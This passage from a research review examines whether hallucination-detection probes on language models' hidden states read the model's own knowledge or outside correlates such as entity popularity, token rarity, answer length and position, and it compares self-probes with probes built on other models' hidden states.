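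| Code recall, Llama | 0.9148 | 0.9712 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.8292 | 0.8221 | 0.8498 | 0.0277 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.7916 | 0.7689 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 |

For Qwen, a classifier given only the code in the answer reached an AUROC of 0.9826, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.94, though high, adds almost nothing here. Memorisation may explain part of the classifier's score. The main test allowed the same codes to appear in both training and test data, so a classifier could recognise an invented code it had already seen labelled as fake. Li and colleagues say that their data can't show how well the method would work on new codes.

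Hidden states seem to contain a modest amount of extra information on both tasks. In all four cases, they close 14% to 17% of the gap between the outside predictor's score and a perfect score. The raw gains are ten times larger for multiple choice because the outside predictor leaves little room for improvement on code recall.

That information need not be self-knowledge. The comparison may also understate how much self-knowledge the hidden states contain, because the baseline includes token probabilities and repeated answers, which come from the model and can reveal what it knows. When Li and colleagues removed these signals from the baseline, the gain from hidden states grew on both tasks. Their full baseline is therefore the right one for deciding whether a probe is worth building, but a predictor that sees only public information is better for deciding what the probe reads.

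*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) found a similar overlap in logic puzzles. The study used Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs each token through the same layers four times. A probe on the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. The model's confidence in its tokens gave only 0.515. On 1,164 further questions, however, token confidence combined with simple features of the question did about as well as the hidden states.

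Kirin then compared pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong. The probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time. A predictor that saw only the question would be at 50%, so the probe can't be relying only on topic, difficulty or fame. But a language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, which suggests that much of the information was visible in the text. The same model wrote both answers, so its knowledge was the same for each. The comparison can therefore show that a probe detects an attempt going wrong, but not that it detects what the model knows.

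### Popularity as a predictor

The popularity of a question's subject is the best-studied outside predictor of factual errors. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, 14,000 questions covering 16 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. They measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views and tested ten models. The correlation between log popularity and a correct answer ranged from about 0.1 for a small model to 0.4 for a version of GPT-3.

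If log popularity is roughly normally distributed among both right and wrong answers, a correlation of 0.4 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.74 for a model that gets 35% of questions right, as GPT-3 did. This is higher than the probe's score on ParaRel with new topics, though the questions and models differ.

Larger models did better mainly on questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters was right 15% of the time and the much larger GPT-3 only 19%. Mallen and colleagues concluded that the question alone can help predict whether a model has memorised a fact. They used this in a system that looks up a document only when the subject's popularity is below a threshold, which improved results on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3.

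Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Models did better when there were more such documents. Unlike page views, this count can differ between two facts about the same person, such as James's birthplace and the name of his primary school. *CoLoTa* (2025), which introduces a dataset on obscure entities, describes the link Kandpal and colleagues found as both correlational and causal.

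Mallen and colleagues also found that popularity hardly matters for some kinds of question. When they asked which country something was in, accuracy was high and showed no trend with popularity. The models could probably guess the country from the name.

A model can also be confident and consistent when it is guessing. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, sorted answers to PopQA questions by how often a model repeated them and how confident it was. For subjects with at most 100 page views a month, the largest group of answers was inconsistent and had low confidence. But GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave confident, consistent answers to about 30% of these questions. Chauhan suggests that the models sometimes pick the most common answer for the type of question, such as "politician" when asked for an occupation. In these cases, the subject's low popularity correctly signals a risk of error even though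 the model is confident.

### Where popularity fails to predict error

In more recent results, the relationship between popularity and error depends on the model and the task. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared 200 entities at each of three popularity levels, measured by the number of statements about each entity in the Wikidata database. The table gives each model's precision, the share of its claims that were correct.

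| Model | Low popularity | Middle | High popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.690 | 0.642 | 0.622 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.374 | 0.428 | 0.480 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.464 | 0.430 | 0.434 |

GPT-5.4 became less precise as popularity rose, while DeepSeek became more precise. GPT-5.4 also recalled a larger share of the facts about popular entities (0.47 against 0.34), so it may have attempted more claims about them and made more mistakes as a result. A predictor based on popularity would need the model's identity as an input.

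Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, found almost no relationship between how common a medical concept was and how often models invented a code for it. They asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to assign codes from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical concepts, to phrases in 272 hospital discharge summaries. Even when the models received the exact phrases to label, 14% to 19% of their codes did not exist. The correlation between how common a concept was and how often its code was invented was −0.039, which is statistically significant but explains about 0.15% of the variation.

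Exposure may still matter for medical codes. Born and colleagues estimated how common each concept was from 100,000 discharge summaries, which measures how often doctors write about it. But a model needs to have seen the concept next to its code, and a common diagnosis may rarely appear that way in ordinary text. Most concepts also appeared only a few times in the test data, so their error rates were noisy, which would weaken any correlation.

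The more revealing experiment in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* has models choose between two similar scientists. In all eight model settings, models made fewer mistakes when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, the opposite of what would happen if they simply preferred famous names. With one version of Claude, the error rate was 17% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 34% when it was not. The study measured fame by combining page views with the length of a scientist's Wikipedia page and its number of external links.

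The structure of the questions probably explains this. Each one ends with a fact that rules out the wrong candidate. For example, a description that fits both Albert Einstein and the physicist Edward Witten ends by saying that the person never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. To choose Witten, a model needs to have learned that Einstein did receive it. The more famous the wrong candidate is, the more likely the model is to have learned the fact that rules them out. When a model had learned the relevant fact about only one of the two scientists, it made more errors if the missing fact was about the wrong candidate. Fame therefore still seems to help a model learn facts, but on these questions the wrong candidate has to be the famous one.

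### Why adjusting for popularity can remove knowledge

A natural response to all this is to adjust for popularity and see what is left of the probe's score. Whether that is fair to the probe depends on how popularity affects both the probe and the model's answers. We can draw the likely causes as three chains, in which each arrow means "affects":

popularity → exposure → knowledge → right answer

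knowledge → internal signal → probe score

popularity → recognisable signs of fame → probe score

The probe's score can follow popularity either through what the model knows or through signs of fame, such as a familiar spelling.

Adjusting for popularity keeps a probe from getting credit for detecting signs of fame, as intended, but it also removes the differences in knowledge that popularity created. If a model's knowledge of a set of facts has a correlation of 0.8 with log popularity, a linear adjustment for log popularity leaves only 36% of the variance in knowledge (1 − 0.8²). A probe that reads only knowledge would then look much weaker than it is.

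The same problem affects the subtraction that Seo and colleagues use. Suppose a test has 100 questions about famous people and 100 about obscure people. The model knows 90 of the answers about the famous people and 10 of those about the obscure ones, and it gets a question right only if it knows the answer. A probe that reads the model's knowledge perfectly has an AUROC of 1. A predictor that uses only whether the person is famous reaches 0.90, which is 80% of the probe's score above chance. Subtraction therefore gives a model-side contribution of only 0.10, even though the probe uses nothing but the model's knowledge.

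Comparing questions within each group works better. Among famous people alone, and among obscure people alone, the knowledge probe still has an AUROC of 1, while the fame predictor drops to 0.5. This comparison relies on the 10 famous people the model is wrong about and the 10 obscure people it is right about. If the model knew every fact about the famous people and none about the obscure ones, no analysis of these questions could tell the two predictors apart. With only a few exceptions to this pattern, the estimate would be very imprecise.

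Adjusting for exposure instead of popularity would remove even more of the variation in what the model knows, because exposure affects that knowledge more directly. Mozafari and colleagues found that page views track exposure poorly among obscure entities, so adjusting for page views probably leaves some real differences in exposure among them. Those differences help a probe that reads familiarity, since they are part of what it should detect.

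Some shortcuts don't have this problem. An incomplete answer key changes which answers count as wrong, and a yes-or-no format makes guessing easier, but neither changes what the model knows. Researchers can remove these two influences with little downside. Topic is more like popularity. A model may do badly on history questions because it was trained on less history, in which case topic predicts errors because it reflects a real lack of knowledge.

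A probe that still predicts errors after an adjustment for popularity must therefore be reading something else, at least as far as the measure of popularity is accurate. If the adjustment removes its ability to predict errors, the probe could be reading either popularity or the model's knowledge. Likewise, although a predictor without access to the model can match 84% of the probe's performance on ParaRel, the probe may have reached the same predictions by reading what LLaMA knows.

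## Token rarity, span length and position in the text

A model's errors can be detectable from the text it writes, even without the question. An invented name may contain rarer tokens than a real one, span more tokens, or come later in the answer. Probes on long text score every name, date and citation separately, so they could pick up any of these correlates of error, which are visible in the text itself.

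### Rare tokens

Obscure people and places often have uncommon names, which break into more and rarer tokens, so rare tokens should tend to go with errors.

Token rarity only loosely matches how unfamiliar a name is, however. "Wilson Brown" is probably two common tokens, although no such player exists. Giannis Antetokounmpo, a very well-known player, may take five or more. A probe that detected rare tokens would flag Antetokounmpo but not Brown, and a probe that detected unfamiliar names would do the reverse.

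A linear probe has some access to the token itself because the hidden state is a sum that starts with the token's own vector, e. Before the sigmoid, the probe's score is therefore

w · h + b = w · e + w · (everything the layers added) + b

The term w · e is the same in every sentence where the token appears. If the vectors of rare tokens share a property, such as unusual length, training can find weights that give those tokens higher scores. Later layers may cancel part of e, so the effect depends on how much of the token's identity remains at the probe's layer.

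Some information about an answer's wording survives into the middle of the network. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) used a regression to reconstruct the wording of multiple-choice answers from hidden states there. The state at the answer's last token explained 8.6% of the variation in wording, and combining all the answer's tokens raised this to 19.1%. The changes between one layer and the next explained only 0.7%. A probe on the combined tokens had more of the wording available but chose the right answer 0.9 percentage points less often. Because these were reasoning questions, the result shows that a probe could use wording but doesn't establish that hallucination probes do.

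The most direct sign that rarity matters is that Galeone and colleagues could classify most of their names from the norm of the input vector alone. But their invented names were easy to spot, and Brzezinka's probes could separate names even when token count could not. Like popularity, rarity is both a confound and a cause of ignorance, so adjusting for it would also remove some of the signal that reflects knowledge.

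### Long names and the highest token score

The span-max rule gives long names more chances of a high score, and a short calculation shows how much this could matter. If each token of a correct name has a probability q of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, the probability of flagging a name with n tokens is

P(flag) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a probe wrongly flags each token with independent probability q = 2%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5.9% for a 3-token name and 18.3% for a 10-token name. The longer name is about three times as likely to cause a false alarm because it has more tokens, even though each token is equally likely to be flagged.

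The tokens of one name are not independent, since they share most of their context and their scores probably rise and fall together. If they always crossed the threshold together, the probability of a false alarm would be 2% for both names. If they moved together half the time and independently the other half, the probabilities would be 3.9% and 10.1%, so the longer name would still cause more than twice as many false alarms. If no two tokens in a name ever crossed the threshold together, the probabilities would reach their maximums of 6% and 20%.

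More false alarms on long names would lower a probe's AUROC if length had nothing to do with error. If invented names are longer than real ones, the same effect raises it. Suppose every invented name has m tokens, every real one has n, and the token scores are pure noise. The highest of the m + n scores is equally likely to belong to any token, so the invented name wins with probability

AUROC = m / (m + n)

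Five tokens against four would give 0.56, and ten against three would give 0.77, from a probe that has learned nothing.

Differences that large are probably uncommon for ordinary entities. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) found in *Hallu Entity* that entities in a set of GPT-3.5 biographies averaged only 1.63 words, though they counted ordinary phrases as well as names. Titles of papers and court cases are much longer. The effect could also be large on mathematics problems, where Obeso and colleagues scored each whole solution by its highest-scoring token. If wrong solutions were all twice as long as right ones, noise alone would give an AUROC of 0.67.

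Training with the span-max loss partly counteracts this. It penalises the probe for the highest-scoring token in a correct entity, so false alarms on long names raise the loss. But if long names are more often wrong in the training text, the same loss trains the probe to score them higher.

Obeso and colleagues' system for declining to answer is probably also sensitive to answer length, because any one token can trigger it. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the system would cut off 18% of correct 200-token answers and 45% of correct 600-token ones.

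### Long answers

The length of the whole answer can also help indicate whether it is right. *The Illusion of Progress* compared several detectors with simple measures of length on three question sets. The table gives average AUROCs, based on GPT-4o-mini's labels of each answer as right or wrong. EigenScore measures how much a model's hidden states vary across several answers to the same question.

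| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length between answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Semantic entropy beat average length on both models, though only by 0.02 on Mistral. Average length beat EigenScore on Mistral but did worse on Llama. EigenScore correlated with length at 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, so much of what it measures may be length. None of these detectors is a trained probe, but a probe with access to the same hidden states could learn length too.

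The paper also counted refusals as hallucinations. Refusals probably have a distinctive length, which may explain some of the length measures' success.

Length can also distort the labels. Many earlier studies marked an answer as wrong if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, was below 0.3. If the reference is the single word "Akron" and a correct answer has n words including "Akron", the score is

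ROUGE-L = 2 / (n + 1)

ROUGE-L can penalize a correct answer for being longer. "He was born in Akron" scores 0.33 and counts as correct, while "LeBron James was born in Akron" scores 0.29 and counts as a hallucination. A detector that measured length would do well on such labels. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, leaving the facts unchanged, the AUROC under these labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on one question set. On the same set, EigenScore's AUROC was 0.873 with ROUGE-L labels but 0.669 with labels from GPT-4o-mini.

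In benchmarks that supply both a right and a wrong answer, the wrong one is often longer. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) analysed 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about financial filings, in which the hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. In *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction*, always picking the shortest candidate gave the right answer 88.8% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.9% on HaluEval, both question-answering sets. A classifier given only the words of the HaluEval answers, without their order, reached an AUROC of 0.966. The paper excluded both sets from its own tests.

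High scores on HaluEval are hard to interpret because the form of an answer can help a probe tell whether it is right. The fame of the question's subject can't help, since each question comes with both a right and a wrong answer. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained linear probes on 400 HaluEval answers for each of three models and reached AUROCs of 0.997 to 0.998. The study's other detectors used repeated sampling or attention patterns, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the score depends on the answers' wording. The classifier that used only the words scored within about 0.03 of the probes.

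Aiersilan also built a test in which the two answers differ in one important word, such as "Paris" or "Berlin" for the capital of France. This makes length nearly useless as a cue, and the probes still scored at least 0.998. However, the 400 items came from only 78 facts, so most facts in the test data must also have appeared in training. A probe could have learned that "Paris" goes with France in this dataset.

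A better way to test whether a score depends on answer length is to hold correctness fixed. *The First Token Knows* (2026) did this for a confidence score taken from the first token of an answer. On PopQA, the score's correlation with answer length was between −0.13 and −0.16 across three models, but shrank to between −0.02 and −0.04 after adjusting for correctness. On TriviaQA, the adjusted correlation was still −0.18 and −0.17 for two of the models. If a probe's score still correlated with length after this adjustment, the probe would be responding to length or to something else correlated with it.

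Length may be a result of the model's ignorance as well as a confound. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that models add detail to keep a wrong answer coherent, and that early errors lead to later ones. A probe that detected length would then detect an effect of the model's ignorance, but any reader can see that effect in the text.

### The first token of an invented passage

Errors are also easier to detect at some positions than at others. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, used RAGTruth, a collection of document-based answers in which annotators marked the unsupported passages. They recomputed the token probabilities of four models and tested how well measures based on them separated invented tokens from the rest. Entropy and perplexity reached AUROCs of nearly 0.8 for the first token of an invented passage, but every measure was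 only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens.

This is probably because the uncertain choice comes at the start. A model that hasn't learned where a player was born may assign similar probabilities to "Dayton" and "Toledo", but once it has written "Day", the fragment "ton" is almost certain. The invented passages were typically six to eight tokens long, so averaging over a whole passage would dilute the one informative score. The span-max rule avoids this but favours long entities.

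Part of the gap may come from the choice of comparison tokens. The non-hallucinated tokens came from anywhere in the text, including the middles of words and stock phrases, where the next token is easy to predict. The first token of a correct name can also be hard to predict. Comparing the first tokens of invented names with those of correct names would show how much of the 0.8 comes from error and how much from the start of a name.

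Snel and Oh suggest that hidden states may show this pattern more strongly, but they didn't test them. A probe's scores need not follow the pattern, because attention can carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In Obeso and colleagues' example of "born in 2002", the informative token is the last one.

### Place in the sentence and type of entity

Yeh and colleagues also found that errors are more common late in a sentence. In the 157 biographies, 9% of the first six words of a sentence were hallucinated, 25% of the middle words and 36% of the last six. A detector that used only a word's zone would have an AUROC of 0.67 if the three zones were equally large, as they are in an 18-word sentence.

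Part of this pattern arises because sentences in a biography tend to begin with the subject's name or a pronoun and end with dates, places and titles. The hallucination rate was 36.2% for numbers but only 13.4% for names of people, probably because the prompt supplied the subject's name. A probe that recognised numbers, or the end of a sentence, could therefore beat chance without any information about what the model knows.

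Yeh and colleagues report that measures based on token probability tend to be overconfident late in a sentence, where errors are most common. A trained probe can learn that late tokens are more likely to be wrong, so some of its advantage over entropy on long text could come from token position.

### Deleting earlier sentences

The most direct test of whether detectors follow position in the text comes from vision-language models, which write text about images. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked six open models to describe 5,000 photographs and marked each object they mentioned as hallucinated if it wasn't in the photograph's list of objects. The models made more of these errors later in their descriptions.

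The researchers compared seven training-free detectors with a baseline that uses only an object's position in the description, counted in tokens. Two of the detectors are black-box, meaning they use only the model's output probabilities, and the other five use its internal states.

They then took objects from the fifth sentence of a description or later and deleted all the sentences before them. This moves the object forward but also removes content, so in a second version they replaced the earlier sentences with filler of about the same length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." The replacement removes most of the content and leaves the position almost unchanged. If a score falls after deletion, the part due to position is

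(fall after deletion − fall after replacement) / fall after deletion

If deletion lowered a score by 1.00 and replacement lowered it by 0.07, position would account for 93% of the drop. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC | Effect of deleting earlier sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the token | 0.722 | Rises, about 46% due to position |
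| Entropy | Spread over possible next tokens | 0.736 | Rises, mostly due to content |
| Internal Confidence | Hidden states of the image only | 0.748 | No change |
| Contextual Lens | Similarity between token and image | 0.823 | Falls, about 20% due to position |
| GLSim | Similarity to the image and the prompt | 0.828 | Falls, about 67% due to position |
| SVAR | Attention to the image | 0.814 | Falls, about 93% due to position |
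| PAS | Attention to the earlier description | 0.834 | Falls, about 98% due to position |
| Position baseline | Position only | 0.832 | Falls by construction |

The position baseline matched the best detectors, and dividing position by the length of the description raised its AUROC to 0.846, higher than any detector's. Averaged over all six models, its AUROC was 0.805, slightly below the best detector's 0.813.

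How PAS and SVAR work partly explains these results. PAS adds up a token's attention to all earlier words of the description, so the sum has more terms for later tokens. A token's attention weights always sum to 1, so a longer description tends to leave less attention for the image, which counts as a sign of hallucination in SVAR. The black-box scores move in the opposite direction, perhaps because a word is less predictable when the preceding text is missing.

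Chen and colleagues ran two further tests of SVAR and PAS. First, they gave LLaVA-1.5-13B a plain grey image in place of the photograph and kept the original description. SVAR and PAS lost almost none of their accuracy, so they barely used the photograph. The black-box detectors and Internal Confidence fell to chance or below. Second, they asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, which moved many of the errors to the start of the description. SVAR and PAS then performed close to chance.

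The detectors did add information beyond position. A classifier that combined position with all seven detectors reached an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for position alone. The detectors also depended less on position in the newer models, Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4. The filler sentences in the replacement test sometimes repeat, unlike real descriptions, so some of the changes may be reactions to odd text.

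### What carries over to text-only models

PAS depends on position because its formula contains a sum that grows with the number of earlier words. A linear probe has no such sum, but it could still learn to follow position from its training labels. If late details are more often wrong in the training text, and the hidden states contain some trace of position, training will reward the probe for using position.

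Later details in long factual answers may well be wrong more often. Chen and colleagues suggest that models mention large, obvious objects first and smaller ones later. A model writing about LeBron James plausibly does something similar, starting with his teams and championships before less familiar details. The LongFact prompts ask for as many names and dates as possible, which would encourage this. Position would then correlate with how well the model knows a detail, and a probe could use either. Asking the model to begin with the least-known facts would separate the two, as the prompt about small objects did.

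The effect of deleting earlier text is harder to interpret when there is no image. A photograph remains available after the deletion, but a sentence in a biography may depend on the deleted text. Without it, "He then moved to Miami" no longer identifies who moved, which is information a knowledge signal would need. A text-only version of the test would have to keep the subject's name in the filler.

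### What long-text probes have been compared with

Obeso and colleagues checked only one of this section's correlates, entity type, in their main results. Those results include no baseline for token rarity, entity length or position, and no scores broken down by any of these. The probe's success on medical answers and on other models' writing doesn't rule out these explanations, since long names and late details can occur in any text.

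The researchers scored the entropy and perplexity baselines by the same span-max rule as the probe, so long names had the same extra chances of a high score. Both baselines still performed much worse than the probe on LongFact. The span-max rule alone is therefore unlikely to explain the probe's lead, although the probe could have learned to use length in other ways.

Liang and Wang's later probes on the same annotations have the same gap, and Rathmayr and colleagues tested length only on answers based on supplied documents.

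## Comparing a model's own hidden states with another model's

Researchers have tested popularity, rarity, length and position as correlates of error, but a probe may use others they haven't thought to test. They can control for many of these at once by giving the same question to a second language model and training a probe on its hidden states to predict the first model's errors. Any cues in the question are available to both models, but only the first model has to answer it.

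A self-probe predicts a model's errors from that model's own hidden states, and an external probe predicts the same errors from another model's. Suppose Gemma has learned where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born and Llama hasn't. If probes read self-knowledge, a probe on Gemma's states should predict whether Gemma will get his birthplace right better than a probe on Llama's states does. If probes read only correlates of error that are available to both models, the two should do about equally well, and the external probe may do better if it comes from a stronger model.

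This comparison is stricter than running a probe on text by another model, as Obeso and colleagues did, because neither model's input includes an answer. The external model also encodes much more information than the small sentence encoder Seo and colleagues used.

### Three models and five question sets

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model was in turn the target, whose errors the probes had to predict. The external probes used the hidden states of the other two models or of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model of similar size that turns text into vectors.

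Three of the question sets test factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two test mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). For each question, the researchers took the last token's hidden state from every fifth layer. They trained a linear probe on each layer's states to predict whether the target model would answer correctly. They averaged the AUROC over layers, then subtracted the best external probe's score from the self-probe's.

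On the full test sets, this gap was mostly absent. External probes matched the self-probes for Llama and Qwen on factual questions, and for all three models in mathematics. Gemma's self-probes scored about 0.02 higher than external probes on factual questions. But Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best external source for predicting the other models' errors, so they probably just represent questions well.

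### How agreement can hide a private signal

The absence of a gap doesn't show that the models lack private information about their own errors. On average, two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. A probe that detects whether Llama will succeed therefore also predicts well whether Gemma will.

Suppose Gemma and Llama each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. Both are right on 40, both are wrong on 40, and each is right alone on 10. An external probe that perfectly predicts whether Llama will be right, and reads nothing about Gemma, predicts Gemma's errors with an AUROC of 0.80. Now suppose Gemma's self-probe reads Gemma's knowledge but misjudges a fifth of the questions Gemma gets right and a fifth of those it gets wrong. Its AUROC is also 0.80, so the two probes score the same even though only the self-probe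 reads Gemma's knowledge.

On the 20 questions where the models disagree, the self-probe still scores 0.80, while the external probe scores 0 because it rates as safe exactly the questions that Gemma gets wrong.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore kept the probes trained on all questions but tested them only on those where the target and the external model disagreed. Gemma and Llama, for example, disagreed on 1,588 of the 10,000 TriviaQA questions. Training only on disagreements would have undermined the test, because Gemma is always wrong on those questions when Llama is right. An external probe could then have predicted Gemma's correctness by learning to detect Llama's and reversing the result.

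Testing on disagreements also removes the influence of difficulty, at least in a simple model. Suppose a model with ability a answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability σ(a − d), where σ is the sigmoid function, and that the two models' results are otherwise independent. Then

P(only Gemma right) / P(only Llama right) = e^(a_Gemma − d) / e^(a_Llama − d) = e^(a_Gemma − a_Llama)

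Difficulty cancels out, so a probe that read difficulty perfectly would score 0.5 on the disagreements. The same holds for popularity if it helps both models equally. Topic does not cancel out if Gemma is better at history and Llama at science, but an external probe can use topic too.

### The gap on disagreements

On the disagreements, self-probes beat the best external probe in all nine factual comparisons (three models on three question sets), and each difference was statistically significant. Small neural networks in place of linear probes gave the same result. The researchers put the gap at about 5%, but this isn't a difference of 0.05 in AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the self-probe closes:

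share closed = (self − best external) / (1 − best external)

If the external probe scores 0.500 and the self-probe 0.525, the share is 5%.

In an appendix, they repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as both a fourth target and another external source, which makes the best external probe harder to beat. The table gives the difference in AUROC between the self-probe and the best external probe in this version, first on all questions and then on the disagreements.

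| Target | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.017 → 0.023 | 0.018 → 0.034 | 0.021 → 0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 → 0.032 | 0.000 → 0.018 | −0.012 → 0.020 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.005 → 0.016 | −0.010 → 0.015 | −0.007 → 0.015 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.014 → 0.000 | −0.010 → 0.022 | −0.006 → 0.015 |

Seven of the nine gaps for the smaller models remain significant on the disagreements, with Gemma and Qwen-2.5-7B on Mintaka as the exceptions. Qwen-3-32B has a significant advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but none on Mintaka. The result therefore isn't limited to small models, though it is no stronger in the larger one.

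The gap also grows with depth. It is near zero or slightly negative in the early layers, becomes reliably positive from about layer 10 to 15, and increases towards the end of the network. A surface property such as token rarity should be readable from the first layers, so this pattern suggests that the gap reflects a later computation, such as retrieving a fact.

In mathematics, the self-probes had no advantage even on the disagreements. The gap stayed near zero on MATH at every depth, and on GSM1K the external probes were better in most layers. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that the structure of a problem determines how hard it is, and that any model can represent that structure. Timing may also matter, because the last token of the question comes before the model has written any of its working, which could run to 2,048 tokens, so the mistake may not have happened yet. A factual answer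 depends mostly on recalling one thing, and the model may already be recalling it when the question ends.

### A penalty for external probes

The worked example also shows a weakness in the test. A probe with no information about Gemma should score 0.50 on the disagreements, but the external probe scored 0 because it relied on Llama's success. Only 0.30 of the self-probe's 0.80 lead comes from reading Gemma's knowledge, and the other 0.50 comes from the external probe scoring below chance.

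Real probes will be much less extreme. Suppose both models' hidden states contain an equally strong private signal of the model's own success, and the probes use no other information. If the self-probe scores 0.52 on the disagreements, the external probe scores 0.48, and half the gap is penalty. Halving the gaps for the three smaller models leaves 0.008 to 0.017. The penalty's share would be smaller if the external probe also used other information, and larger if the external model had the stronger private signal.

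However, the penalty probably can't explain the whole gap. It arises only if something in Llama's hidden states tracks Llama's successes more closely than it tracks Gemma's, which is roughly what a private signal is. A public feature, such as a topic that Llama knows well and represents clearly, could have a similar effect. A fairer test would use the hidden states of a third model, Qwen, to predict Gemma's errors where Gemma and Llama disagree. Qwen would sometimes agree with Gemma and sometimes with Llama, so its probe would not be wrong by construction.

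In their appendix, Ashuach and colleagues discuss the related objection that disagreements are harder questions, which alone might favour self-probes. They reply that difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe about equally, whereas the external probes lose much more. But the penalty would also make external probes lose more, so this reply doesn't rule it out.

### Scores near chance

All the scores on the disagreements are low. Both probes' scores can be calculated from the size of the gap between them and the share it closes. For the three smaller models, the self-probes score roughly 0.50 to 0.57 on the disagreements and the best external probes 0.48 to 0.56, compared with about 0.74 to 0.81 for both on the full sets. With 1,600 questions, a probe that guessed at random would score between 0.47 and 0.53 about 95% of the time. Since no probe predicts these questions well, the evidence for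 a private signal is that the small differences between probes are consistent.

A probe that read a model's knowledge perfectly would score close to 1 on the questions where the models disagree, because the model either knows the answer or doesn't. The drop to 0.57 or below suggests that most of what a self-probe picks up on ordinary questions is common to all the models, such as the question's difficulty or its subject's fame.

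But the low scores may also understate the private signal. The average includes early layers, where there is no gap, while at the best layer the gaps for the smaller models are 0.03 to 0.08. Disagreements tend to involve facts that a model has only partly learned, where a small difference in wording might change the answer.

Grading errors are also concentrated among the disagreements. On factual questions, an answer counted as right if it contained one of the accepted names for the correct answer. Suppose this method misgraded a random 3% of each model's answers. If the models appeared to disagree on 20% of the questions, roughly a quarter of those disagreements would come from grading errors, which no probe of the model's knowledge could predict.

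### Two models with the same architecture

An older experiment tested for a private signal without external probes, and so without the penalty. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. One had trained on four passes through a high-quality collection of text, and the other on a single pass mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then trained each model to estimate the probability that it knew the answer to a TriviaQA question.

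Model A alone was right on 650 test questions, and model B alone on 826. Each model was more confident on the questions that only it got right. A's average estimate was 0.463 on its own questions and 0.408 on B's, a difference of 0.055. B's was 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's, a difference of 0.068. The models differ only in their training, as in the thought experiment about Wilson Brown. But the web text may simply have made B better at certain topics, and B could have learned from its own record which topics those were.

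The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's successes. On B's answers, a predictor that started from B reached an AUROC of 0.872 and one that started from A reached 0.846. On A's answers, both reached 0.863. The researchers called the results "mixed but encouraging".

### Correctness predictors shared across models

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, studied much larger models and reached the more negative conclusion that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether a given model would correctly answer a question from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

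These accuracies aren't very informative, because Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, and a predictor that always predicted "yes" would have done about as well as either model. The AUROC doesn't have this problem.

| Predictor | Predicting Qwen's errors | Predicting Llama's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 |

Qwen is the better predictor of both models, which probably reflects its general strength. To cancel this out, we can average each model's lead over the other at predicting its own errors:

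½ [(0.763 − 0.732) + (0.747 − 0.753)] = 0.0125

The same calculation on Kadavath and colleagues' AUROCs gives 0.013. Both values are small enough to be noise, and Xiao and colleagues found no consistent advantage for self-prediction across five model families. But both calculations use full test sets, where agreement between models would hide most of a private signal, so the results don't conflict with those of Ashuach and colleagues. MMLU also tests reasoning, which may leave less for a private signal to contribute.

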